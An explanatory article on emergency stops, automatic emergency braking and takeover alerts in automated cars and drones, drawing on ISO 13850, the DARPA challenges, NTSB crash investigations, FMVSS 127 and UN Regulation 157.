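# Emergency stop and human override in autonomous vehicles and drones, and their limits in shared airspace

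## What is an emergency stop, and what does it assume?

An emergency stop halts a machine to avert or reduce a hazard. A person triggers it with a single action, typically by pressing a large red button. It is one form of human override, which covers any way a person can interrupt or take over from a machine that otherwise runs by itself. Factories had emergency stops long before driverless cars existed, and engineers have since extended the idea to automated road vehicles and to drones, which are aircraft with no pilot on board. Both are commonly designed to stop and call a person when something goes wrong. How well this works depends on how the machine can stop. A car can brake to a standstill in its lane. Some drones can hover, but fixed-wing drones have to keep moving to stay up, and either kind may share the sky with aircraft whose pilots do not know it is there.

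### The industrial rule

The standard text on emergency stops is ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO based the first edition, *Safety of machinery* (1996), on a European standard, EN 418:1992, and revised it in 2006 and again in 2015, the current edition. The definition has barely changed across the three. A single human action must start an emergency stop, which is meant to avert or reduce hazards to people and damage to the machinery or the work in progress. Automatic protections, such as a guard that cuts the motor when someone opens it, are therefore not emergency stops. With driverless vehicles, people often use the term even when no person started the stop.

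ISO allows two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators (the motors, cylinders and other mechanisms that produce movement) or uses a clutch to disconnect them from the dangerous parts, with braking if necessary. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, and cuts it only once the machine is at rest. The designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment, because cutting power immediately is sometimes more dangerous. For example, a robot arm that goes limp in mid-swing may drop what it is carrying. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, a clamp that grips by magnetism, which may have to stay on during an emergency stop because a part that comes loose from a spinning machine is itself a hazard.

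When someone presses the emergency stop button, it latches mechanically, and the stop command persists until a person resets the button by hand at the same spot. The reset only permits a restart and does not start the machine itself. If people have pressed several buttons, each needs its own reset. This prevents anyone at a distant panel from starting a conveyor while a colleague is reaching into it. If the trigger is a rope along the machine, the instructions must tell the operator to inspect the machinery along the rope's whole length before resetting, to find out why the stop was activated. The procedure assumes that a person can walk to the machine and inspect it.

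Four clauses of the 2006 text matter for everything that follows:

- The stop overrides all other functions in all operating modes, although it may not impair equipment for releasing trapped people.
- It halts dangerous movement without creating additional hazards, and without any further action by anyone.
- The operator who decides to use it does not have to consider the resulting effects.
- Machines whose risk an emergency stop would not lessen are exempt.

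The clause that frees the operator from weighing the effects of a stop was added after the first edition, in 2006. It makes sense for a person with half a second to act, but it works only if the designer has already established that stopping will not make matters worse in any state the machine can get into. On a factory floor this is manageable, since the machine is bolted down, its neighbours are known and a fence keeps most people out. The override clause makes a design mistake more serious, because the stop takes priority even if the designer has missed a case in which keeping the machine moving would have been better.

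ISO does not name any machines that fall under the exemption. An aeroplane in cruise would be a natural candidate, at least by analogy, because cutting its engines makes it descend while still moving at speed.

All four clauses remain in the 2015 edition, which ISO has had under periodic review since October 2025. The most relevant addition is the "span of control", the section of machinery that a given button stops. The span is normally the whole machine, but ISO permits narrower spans where, for example, stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards. This is about as close as the industrial standard comes to addressing traffic. Vehicles at a junction are also linked, in that when one stops the others have to respond, but no designer has planned them as a single system or assessed what happens when any one of them stops.

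### Pause and Disable

Three races held by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, provided an early and unusually well-documented test of emergency stops on driverless vehicles. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for the first race, a desert run in March 2004, required every vehicle to carry a radio-controlled stop with two modes. In the "normal" mode, the vehicle's own computers stopped it promptly, all systems stayed on, and the vehicle could resume when the signal ended. The "disable" mode shut down the engine and as many other systems as needed to ensure the vehicle stopped. DARPA preferred that this mode latch, or stay in effect until reset, and expected to use it only if the normal stop had failed or the vehicle was out of the race. Each vehicle also needed an external stop button that a person could press safely while the vehicle moved at walking pace. By the third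 race, in 2007, the two radio commands were called Pause and Disable.

Disable recognisably derives from the category 0 stop. Pause is harder to classify, because both of ISO's categories end with the power off and the machine latched until somebody attends to it, whereas a paused robot stays live and drives away when an official lifts the command. DARPA partly allowed for this by requiring each vehicle to sound an alarm and flash amber lights whenever it was able to move, even while standing still and computing a path, and to go quiet after an emergency stop. The warnings had to run for at least five seconds before the vehicle could set off. A bystander could therefore tell whether an official had halted a robot or it had halted by itself and might start again at any moment.

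Officials soon found that a stop they could undo was useful for managing traffic. In the 2005 race, as DARPA (2006) reported to Congress, a crewed control vehicle with a stop transmitter followed each robot around a 132-mile desert course. Officials paused Stanford's car a few times because it was closing on the robot ahead and had no room to pass, according to Tom's Hardware's live report, *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge 2005* (2005). When one robot overtook another, officials would pause the slower one so that the faster robot had only stationary obstacles to deal with, as the leader of Team Mojavaton recalled in Automation Notebook's *Team Mojavaton Tackles DARPA's Latest Urban Challenge* (2007). DARPA also halted TerraMax, a very large and heavy entrant, at sunset some 80 miles into the course, for the safety of the crew following it.

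In the desert the robots were mostly strung out along a track. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, put eleven of them on the streets of a disused air base in California for six hours, along with human-driven traffic cars. Each robot again had a chase vehicle whose driver could pause or disable it. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, in *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, reconstructed the collisions and close calls from vehicle logs and the race webcast. They came from the two teams whose cars hit each other in the best-known crash, and they blame both designs. The collisions happened at low speed on a closed course and caused minor scrapes, but the account is useful because the logs record the timing of commands to a fraction of a second.

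About an hour and a half into the race, a robot called Ben was following a slower one called Knight Rider. DARPA waited until both were on George Boulevard, which had two lanes in the same direction, and paused Knight Rider in the right-hand lane to let Ben by. Officials expected Ben to stay in the left lane and merge right once it was past. Ben's software had a routine for passing a stopped vehicle, but the programmers had not provided for a lane change at the start of a two-lane road with a stationary vehicle in the lane Ben was moving into. Ben began the lane change as if Knight Rider were not there. The officials then paused Ben, and it stopped in time.

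Knight Rider's stop, judged by itself, worked perfectly. The vehicle received the command, halted and stayed put. But the robot behind it, which had simply been following, now faced a manoeuvre it could not perform, and a second stop was needed to correct the effect of the first. By ISO's wording, the official who pressed Pause should not have needed to consider the effects, but they depended on the other vehicle's software, which the official could not inspect.

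An emergency stop can also come too late, as it did when MIT's car, Talos, collided with a robot called Caroline. Talos was crossing an open area towards an exit, with a fence on its left and Caroline, at first stationary, on its right. Its software classed anything slower than 3 metres per second as a static obstacle, because a lower threshold produced too many false reports of movement. So when Caroline crept forward, Talos kept adjusting its path as if Caroline were a fixed object. Just before contact, Talos ran out of possible paths and triggered what the team called a "planner emergency stop". The brakes came on, but both vehicles were still moving and they touched. DARPA's Pause came after the collision. Neither the automatic stop nor the human command prevented the collision, because both depended on evidence that appeared only when the gap had nearly closed.

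An hour and a half later, Talos collided with Cornell's car, Skynet. Skynet had braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist, because of an error in how its software matched sensor readings. The software deleted the phantom after about two seconds, but by then the planner had declared the lane blocked, and the car backed up one vehicle length. Talos, approaching from behind, treated the halting Skynet as another static object and pulled out to pass. Skynet then moved forward at about 1.5 metres per second. Talos lost its last workable path 0.55 seconds before impact, and the human Pause command reached it 0.4 seconds before. It was travelling at about 2 metres per second, hit at 1.5, and stopped three quarters of a second later.

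Every route Talos's planner considered ended at a place where the car could come to rest, so in normal driving it always had a safe stop available. That stop was safe only as long as the surroundings stayed as the planner had mapped them. When Skynet's movement closed off every route, Talos braked as hard as it could along the steering angle of its last valid plan and hit Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that the car should leave its lane if that would avoid a collision. Perception has improved greatly since 2007, and a modern system would be less likely to mistake a slowly moving car for a stationary object. But a vehicle still keeps moving while it brakes, and if a person has to see trouble and press a button first, it also travels farther during their reaction time.

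### When nobody presses the button

On public roads and in the air, the stop increasingly starts without any human action. When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a stable, lower-risk state, usually standing still, which developers call the *minimal risk condition*. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is whatever the vehicle does to get there. A drone cannot receive human commands during *lost link*, the loss of its radio connection to the remote pilot, who is responsible for flying or supervising it from the ground. The drone then follows a failsafe, a response set in advance such as hovering, returning or landing.

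A lost connection is simpler to handle on the ground. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically and immediately if it detects no validation signal within a specified time, just as it must when it receives a stop signal or detects a fault in a safety-related part. This rule is prudent because radio links fail for very ordinary reasons. One team in the 2007 race, led by engineers from Ford, knew that its secondary emergency stop would fail if people keyed more than one device on the 2.4 GHz band, such as a hand-held radio, at the same time. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008) report in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* that this happened during an inspection visit by DARPA. A machine on the ground that stops by mistake usually loses only some working time, but an aircraft in flight may have no way to stop immediately.

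### Four assumptions

A stop, whether started by a person or an automatic system, makes things safer only if the machine and its surroundings meet certain conditions. In a factory, these conditions are usually met without anyone having to think about them.

The most basic assumption is that **the machine can stand still**. A wheeled vehicle can, given enough distance to brake. The European rules for autonomous mobile machinery rely on this, allowing a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, because its wings hold it up only while air flows over them. A drone with rotors can hover, but only for as long as its battery lasts.

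An emergency stop also assumes that **standing still is stable**, which can be false even for a wheeled vehicle. The Ford-led team's robot was a large pick-up truck with an electronically controlled brake system adapted from a production anti-lock unit. Such units are built for short bursts of work, and this one could hold the truck at a complete stop for no more than ten minutes, much as a drone can hover only for a limited time. If the unit overheated or an internal timer ran out, the truck lost its main brakes and began to roll at the engine's idle speed, and a Pause command could not stop it. DARPA had seen a similar failure on its inspection visit and suggested shifting into park during long pauses, which the team adopted. At the qualifying rounds, after seven hours waiting in the sun, the truck rolled across a street and on to a lawn. Officials sent a Pause, which had no effect, and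 then a Disable, which worked because it applied the parking brake. The logs showed that the brake unit had reported excessive temperature and would not apply pressure.

A stop also assumes that **others can avoid the stopped machine**, which Ben nearly failed to do. An episode from the first hour of the same race suggests that people find it awkward too. Skynet had pulled out to pass a queue and was caught in the oncoming lane as other robots turned towards it. Officials paused the robots that were face to face, released the oncoming one first, and later had to do the same again when Ben arrived. Ben drove past the paused Skynet without leaving the road. The human driver of Ben's chase vehicle had the same gap but went up on to the kerb to get by. Fletcher and colleagues read this as the ordinary human reluctance to drive in front of an occupied vehicle, even a stationary one, since it may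 start moving. That worry is reasonable with Pause, which leaves the machine live. The officials' solution also required someone who could see all the vehicles and had authority over each of them to decide which moved first. Public roads have no such person. Airspace sometimes has an air traffic controller, but a controller cannot pause an airliner while a drone's problem is resolved.

Finally, a stop assumes that **someone will come**. Someone has to release ISO's latched button by hand, and DARPA's desert race also relied on people to deal with stopped vehicles. DARPA required every vehicle to have an easily reached control for shifting into neutral, so that people could push a dead one out of the path of those behind. A robot that had not moved within ten minutes of the stop signal's release counted as disabled, and officials could move it if it was in the way. They also agreed to watch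 over stopped vehicles until a team member arrived, or until two hours after the last competitor had passed. Every robot in 2005 and 2007 had a crew. A commercial service with that much staff would have little reason to be driverless, and robotaxis with help further away have since been stranded in traffic.

A stopped vehicle can fail by waiting too long, even with help close by. In the 2007 final, the Ford-led team's truck halted at a stop sign because its sensors mistook the hump of the road ahead, or perhaps a rain gutter, for a kerb. Normally it would have waited about 90 seconds and then relaxed the restriction. But during the qualifying rounds the team had made that timer ten times longer while working on another problem, and had forgotten to change it back. DARPA disqualified the truck for excessive delay. McBride and colleagues write that when the team came to collect it, the planner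 was already showing a valid path and was waiting for the timer to run out.

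## How does automatic emergency braking decide to brake, and when does it brake wrongly?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when its software predicts a collision. Unlike an emergency stop, it starts without any human action, and a driver can usually override it. The software has a second or two to act. It can fail to brake for a real obstacle or brake hard when there is no danger.

### From detection to full braking

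In its 2023 proposal for a national standard, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a set of sensors and sub-systems that detect an imminent crash, then brake if the driver has not, or add force if the driver is braking too gently. The sensors are usually a forward-facing camera, a radar, or both. Radar measures distance and closing speed well, while a camera is better at telling what an object is and which lane it is in. Software links successive readings of the same object into a track, with a position, speed and direction. It needs the track to filter out stray readings and predict whether the object will still be in the way when the car gets there.

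Two quantities matter most for an object in the car's path. *Time to collision* is the distance divided by the closing speed. A car doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a stationary vehicle 28 m ahead has about two seconds. The *required deceleration* is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the distance. Here it is about 3.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. At the same speed but only 10 m away, it is 9.6 m/s², close to the limit for good tyres on dry asphalt (about 9.8 m/s², or 1 g). If the vehicle ahead is also slowing down, the software has to allow for that.

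Designs differ, but a typical system first warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does nothing, it brakes partially, which slows the car and is hard to ignore. It brakes fully when the deceleration needed to avoid a collision approaches the most the tyres can deliver. Designers generally require more certainty for braking than for a warning because needless full braking can cause a crash.

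High speed makes the decision harder because the system must brake earlier to prevent a collision. The shortest time to collision at which braking can still prevent contact is the closing speed divided by twice the available deceleration. At 1 g, this is 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 100 km/h, and the distance quadruples from about 10 m to 39 m. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, so at 100 km/h a driver can still steer around an obstacle after it is too late to brake for it. A system that always brakes early enough to avoid contact will therefore sometimes brake just as the driver is about to pull out and pass.

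This is one reason drivers can override AEB. On many cars, pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply cancels the braking, because designers take either action as a sign that the driver is responding to the hazard. Overriding a false activation is harder, since the driver first has to realise that nothing is there, and by then the car may have lost much of its speed.

Honda sold one of the first cars with automatic collision braking, the Inspire, in Japan in 2003. Volvo made its City Safety system standard on the XC60 in 2008, with a laser sensor that worked only up to 30 km/h. In 2016 twenty carmakers voluntarily committed to fit AEB to nearly all new light vehicles in the US by September 2022. The feature spread from expensive models to ordinary ones well before any US rule required it.

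### How many crashes it prevents

The best recent evidence is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, run by the non-profit MITRE, which also did the analysis. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records by vehicle identification number with police crash reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash.

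Crash reports do not show how far each car was driven, so a simple count would mislead. PARTS instead compared two kinds of crash: those in which the car hit the vehicle in front, which AEB should prevent, and those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which served as a measure of exposure to traffic. The basic calculation is:

Reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

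If cars without AEB run into others 100 times for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with AEB run into others 51 times for every 100 times they are hit, the reduction is 49%. The analysts then adjusted for factors such as driver age, weather, speed limit and model year.

The PARTS study found 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes among cars with AEB, all of which also had forward collision warning. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries, but 41.8% for serious or fatal ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB was not designed to handle. Systems have improved, with the reduction rising from 45.5% in model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in 2021–2023. AEB was less effective in bad weather and in full-size pickups. However, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded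 by insurers, found that it cut pickups' rear-end crashes by 43%, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. Cars with pedestrian AEB had only 8.5% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 13.2%.

If AEB brakes for no reason and another car hits the braking car from behind, the study counts that crash as a measure of exposure to traffic. False activations would therefore make AEB look slightly better than it is. This bias is unlikely to be large, because AEB would have to nearly double the rate at which cars are hit from behind to produce the whole 49%, and PARTS cites work using miles driven that supports its choice of control. But the study does not measure how often AEB brakes wrongly. It also recorded only whether the factory had fitted AEB, so some of the cars may have had it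 switched off.

### Stationary cars at highway speed

The main evidence on missed hazards comes from two 2024 crashes described in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 120 km/h at night hit a Honda CR-V standing in the centre lane of an interstate, killing the Honda's driver. Just over a week later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E doing 117 km/h through a 72 km/h work zone hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a stationary Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of both. The Fords were in BlueCruise, a mode that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked. NTSB put most of the blame on the drivers, one distracted by the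 navigation screen and the other drunk and probably using a phone, but it also examined why automatic emergency braking had not helped.

The Mach-E's AEB combines radar and camera data, and brakes only when the combined data give high confidence that an obstacle is real. Radar alone does not reliably distinguish stationary obstacles from bridges, signs and guardrails, which also return a signal. A system that braked for every stationary object its radar detected would brake under overpasses. Ford told the NTSB that, at highway speed and at night, it would not expect current AEB systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to trigger braking.

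Sensor data recorded by the Philadelphia car show that two seconds before impact the system was tracking a moving car, probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stationary vehicles. The system registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 m. The camera had still not identified a threat, so the detection probably came from radar alone. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds and never requested braking.

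By then nothing could have prevented the collision. Stopping from about 114 km/h in the remaining 15 m would have required a deceleration of roughly 3.4 g, more than three times what the tyres could provide. Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was about 64 m away. The Ford needed about 58 m to stop, assuming, as NTSB does elsewhere in its report, that the brakes took 0.2 seconds to build up and then slowed the car at 1 g. Braking immediately at that point would therefore just have avoided the crash, though the swerving Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until shortly before then.

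The tests that carmakers had to do well in at the time did not cover this situation. NHTSA's rating programme and IIHS tested AEB against a stopped car at no more than 40 km/h, and the European equivalent tested it at up to 80 km/h. The Mach-E scored well in all three. In San Antonio, the recorder showed that AEB was switched on, but the car was going 50% faster than the highest speed in those tests.

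The Mach-E's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, did not make up for the limits of emergency braking. Ford designed it to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 105 km/h, unless the sensors have previously detected them moving. Ford told NTSB that this was to avoid phantom braking, in which a car slows sharply for something like a sign or a bridge support and surprises the drivers behind. The owner's manual did not mention the limit, so a driver who had seen the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic all evening would have had little reason to suspect it.

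### Braking with nothing in the way

Ford's worry about the traffic behind is reasonable, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and the first brakes at 8 m/s², as it might if AEB braked hard for a shadow. It stops in 48.2 m. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which the second car covers 41.7 m, and then brakes at 7 m/s² and needs another 55.1 m. The gap between them has to make up the difference:

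Gap = 41.7 + 55.1 − 48.2 = 48.6 m

To avoid hitting the first car, the second needs a gap of about 49 m, or 1.75 seconds at 100 km/h. Reaction time accounts for all but 7 m of that. With a gap of one second, which is common on busy motorways, the second car hits the first about three seconds after the braking starts, at a closing speed of roughly 48 km/h. If the second car also has AEB and starts braking after half a second, it needs only 21 m. The same figures apply when the first car brakes for a real obstacle, but then the braking has at least prevented another collision or made it less severe.

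The 1.5 seconds also assumes a driver who is paying attention, and people supervising an automated car can take longer to respond.

Regulators regularly hear of false braking, though mostly through complaints. NHTSA has investigated about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles over reports that AEB braked with nothing ahead, and Hyundai issued a recall over false braking in 2026. The consequences can be worse on heavy trucks. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, and some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in the travel lane, as Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reported in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026). A truck stopped there is the kind of obstacle that the Mach-E failed to detect. Truckers have also told regulators that the shadow of an overpass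 and guardrails on a bend set off the brakes.

Other driver-assistance features can also cause phantom braking. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into some 416,000 Teslas after owners complained of sudden braking at highway speed. The complaints concerned cars whose speed was being controlled by driver-assistance features, including adaptive cruise control, and NHTSA treated the braking as separate from AEB. It has since closed the investigation. Adaptive cruise control works only when the driver has turned it on and brakes routinely to keep a distance, while AEB runs in the background and brakes when it predicts a crash. Which system braked matters for finding the fault and deciding which rules apply, but sudden braking endangers the driver behind in either case.

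None of this evidence shows how often automatic emergency braking brakes wrongly. Complaints come only from people who choose to report, and a false activation that ends without a crash usually leaves no official record. In 2024 NHTSA said there were too few data to determine how often false activations happen or how they unfold.

### Tempe and the suppressed second

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows what can happen when engineers go too far in avoiding false alarms. An Uber test car, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental automated driving system and a human operator on board, hit Herzberg at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which left ample time to stop from about 70 km/h.

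The software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crossing. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier track when predicting where she would go, so it never projected a path from her steady progress across the road. At several points it predicted that she would stay still or continue along the neighbouring lane.

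The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had been concerned about false alarms that made the car brake or swerve hard unnecessarily, so they had added a one-second delay called *action suppression*. During the delay, the software held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The car would then brake hard only if that could avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and start to slow gradually. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The alert sounded, and the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

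Braking at once would probably not have stopped the car, but one second of braking at 7 m/s² cuts the speed by 25 km/h, and the chance of killing a pedestrian falls steeply over that range. The all-or-nothing condition was therefore a separate mistake from the delay. AEB in ordinary cars brakes even when it is too late to avoid contact, because a slower impact is less harmful.

The Volvo came with such a system. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations and found that its AEB would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Uber relied on its operator to deal with emergencies, and the operator had been looking at a phone.

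The Tempe crash and the two Ford crashes happened partly because the designers had required strong evidence before the car could brake hard. In Tempe, the sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than five seconds, so changing a rule in Uber's software would have helped. In Philadelphia, however, the sensors produced almost no usable evidence until it was too late. Lowering the threshold in the Fords would have made them brake more often for bridges and signs, and improving them probably required better sensing.

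### The US standard

NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024 and amended it slightly that November in response to carmakers' objections. It applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The standard requires AEB to work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian (NHTSA, 2024). In track tests at speeds of up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the target. The targets include stopped, slower and braking vehicles, and pedestrians in daylight and darkness. In one test, both cars are travelling at 80 km/h and may be as little as 12 m apart when the leader brakes. The car behind covers that distance in about half a second, before the driver in the earlier example would have reacted.

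Two other tests check for false activations. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, the kind road crews lay over a hole, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked cars outside its lane, as 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes. AEB may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. The standard also requires a warning light if the system detects a malfunction, and bars carmakers from fitting a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. Drivers of the 2022 Mach-E could turn AEB off until the next start and still use BlueCruise.

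NTSB applied the standard to the two Ford crashes. Both Fords were going faster than 100 km/h, so the standard would have required AEB to brake but not to avoid the collision. If AEB in the San Antonio crash had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 100 km/h, the Ford would have hit the Honda at about 63 km/h instead of 120 km/h. Based on one set of US crash data, that cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to under 1%. In Philadelphia, the standard would have required AEB to stop a car in time if it was obeying the work-zone speed limit.

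Carmakers objected that a no-contact rule would cause more false activations. A system that has to avoid contact at high speed must brake earlier, on less evidence. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may step back on their own. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main US lobby, presented simulations in which a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction and the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than any following driver could. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h.

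NHTSA refused, calling the risk speculative because the carmakers had no data showing that false activations would increase. Its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in current cars and estimated benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so the benefits could still exceed the costs if the rate rose considerably. NHTSA also calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would result in about 2,200 more minor injuries and one more death a year. The agency said it would continue to handle false activations outside the two tests through defect investigations and recalls.

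NHTSA is probably right that the benefits outweigh the harm, given how many crashes AEB already prevents. It is less convincing when it describes false activations as engineering failures that the standard does not cause. With the same sensors, making AEB more sensitive generally produces more false activations. Better sensors ease this trade-off, so much depends on how fast they improve. The standard also tests for missed braking more thoroughly than for false braking. It lists many situations in which the car must brake, with no second attempts, and only two in which it must not.

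In 2024, automatic emergency braking appeared to be improving. Only 10% of the 2023 models that IIHS tested avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h, compared with 56% of the 2024 models, and in NHTSA's own tests a car priced below the market average came close to meeting the whole standard. But NHTSA's release of 24 November 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says that the technology has not progressed as much as expected and that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

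The proposed extension would move the compliance date for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The current dates stand until NHTSA adopts it. NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which it said in 2024 nobody could supply.

The Alliance sued over the standard in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). They also cite NHTSA's original estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The rule covers only new vehicles, so its full benefits would take many years to arrive even without a delay, but a later start means more cars on the road that do not meet it. Advocates for Highway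 and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, said the delay was unnecessary and was especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which use automatic braking to avoid crashes (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

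## How do automated vehicles alert the person in charge, and how fast can that person respond?

In the Tempe and Philadelphia crashes, the car's alert came in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. An alert has to get a person's attention, tell them what is wrong or what to do, and leave them time to act. An earlier alert, like earlier automatic braking, is based on weaker evidence, so it is more often unnecessary.

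### Ten seconds on the motorway

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the alert sequence for automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. Unlike BlueCruise, these systems do not need the driver to supervise them, and the car can let the driver use its screens for other things.

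When the car needs the driver back, it goes through four steps:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over. It combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and shuts off any entertainment on the car's built-in screens. The car keeps driving, perhaps more slowly, and should not stop unless the situation requires it.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the demand becomes more insistent. If the car is moving, the demand must now include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
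3. After ten seconds at the earliest, if the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². A car approved for more than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes to reach a better stopping place, such as the hard shoulder.
4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car stays where it is until a person drives it away, and the driver cannot turn the system back on until the next engine start.

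When the car must issue the demand depends on the cause. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's exit, it must do so early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in ten seconds and needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s², so it must issue the demand at least 524 m before the exit. For roadworks, bad weather or a load falling off a truck, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately, without giving the driver ten seconds to respond.

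During the ten seconds the driver has to respond, the car must still avoid collisions, braking fully if necessary, and be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any operating speed. The driver is therefore needed mainly to let the journey continue.

The car also has to check that the driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a transition demand. Otherwise, it must detect at least two different signs of activity, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, from the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a transition demand. If a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h and the carmaker uses each interval in full, the car drives on for 30 + 15 + 10 seconds and then brakes for nine. It stops just over a minute later and more than 2 km down the road, which is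 tolerable only if the car can drive itself for that minute.

### How quickly drivers take over

Ten seconds is long compared with the average response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table gives the average change in takeover time when experimenters varied a single condition.

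| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task with both hands free | +0.29 s |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone* | −1.41 s |

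*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers using a handheld device take 1.33 seconds longer to take over, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 48 m. Sound and vibration probably help because they reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. How much difference having any alert makes is less clear. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a 64.7% shorter takeover time, while Zhang and colleagues found a difference of 0.58 seconds, only about a fifth of their overall mean takeover time.

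Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had a longer *time budget*, the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Many people evidently finish what they are doing first if they can, so measured takeover times depend on how soon drivers are willing to respond as well as how fast they are able to. The 2.72-second figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast people could respond in an emergency.

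The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much time a designer should allow, because slower drivers may run out of time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and stress that takeover times have a long tail. When Melcher and colleagues gave drivers ten seconds' notice at 100 km/h, the median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times vary more in conditions where the average is longer. A distraction that slows the typical driver by a second may therefore slow the slowest drivers by more.

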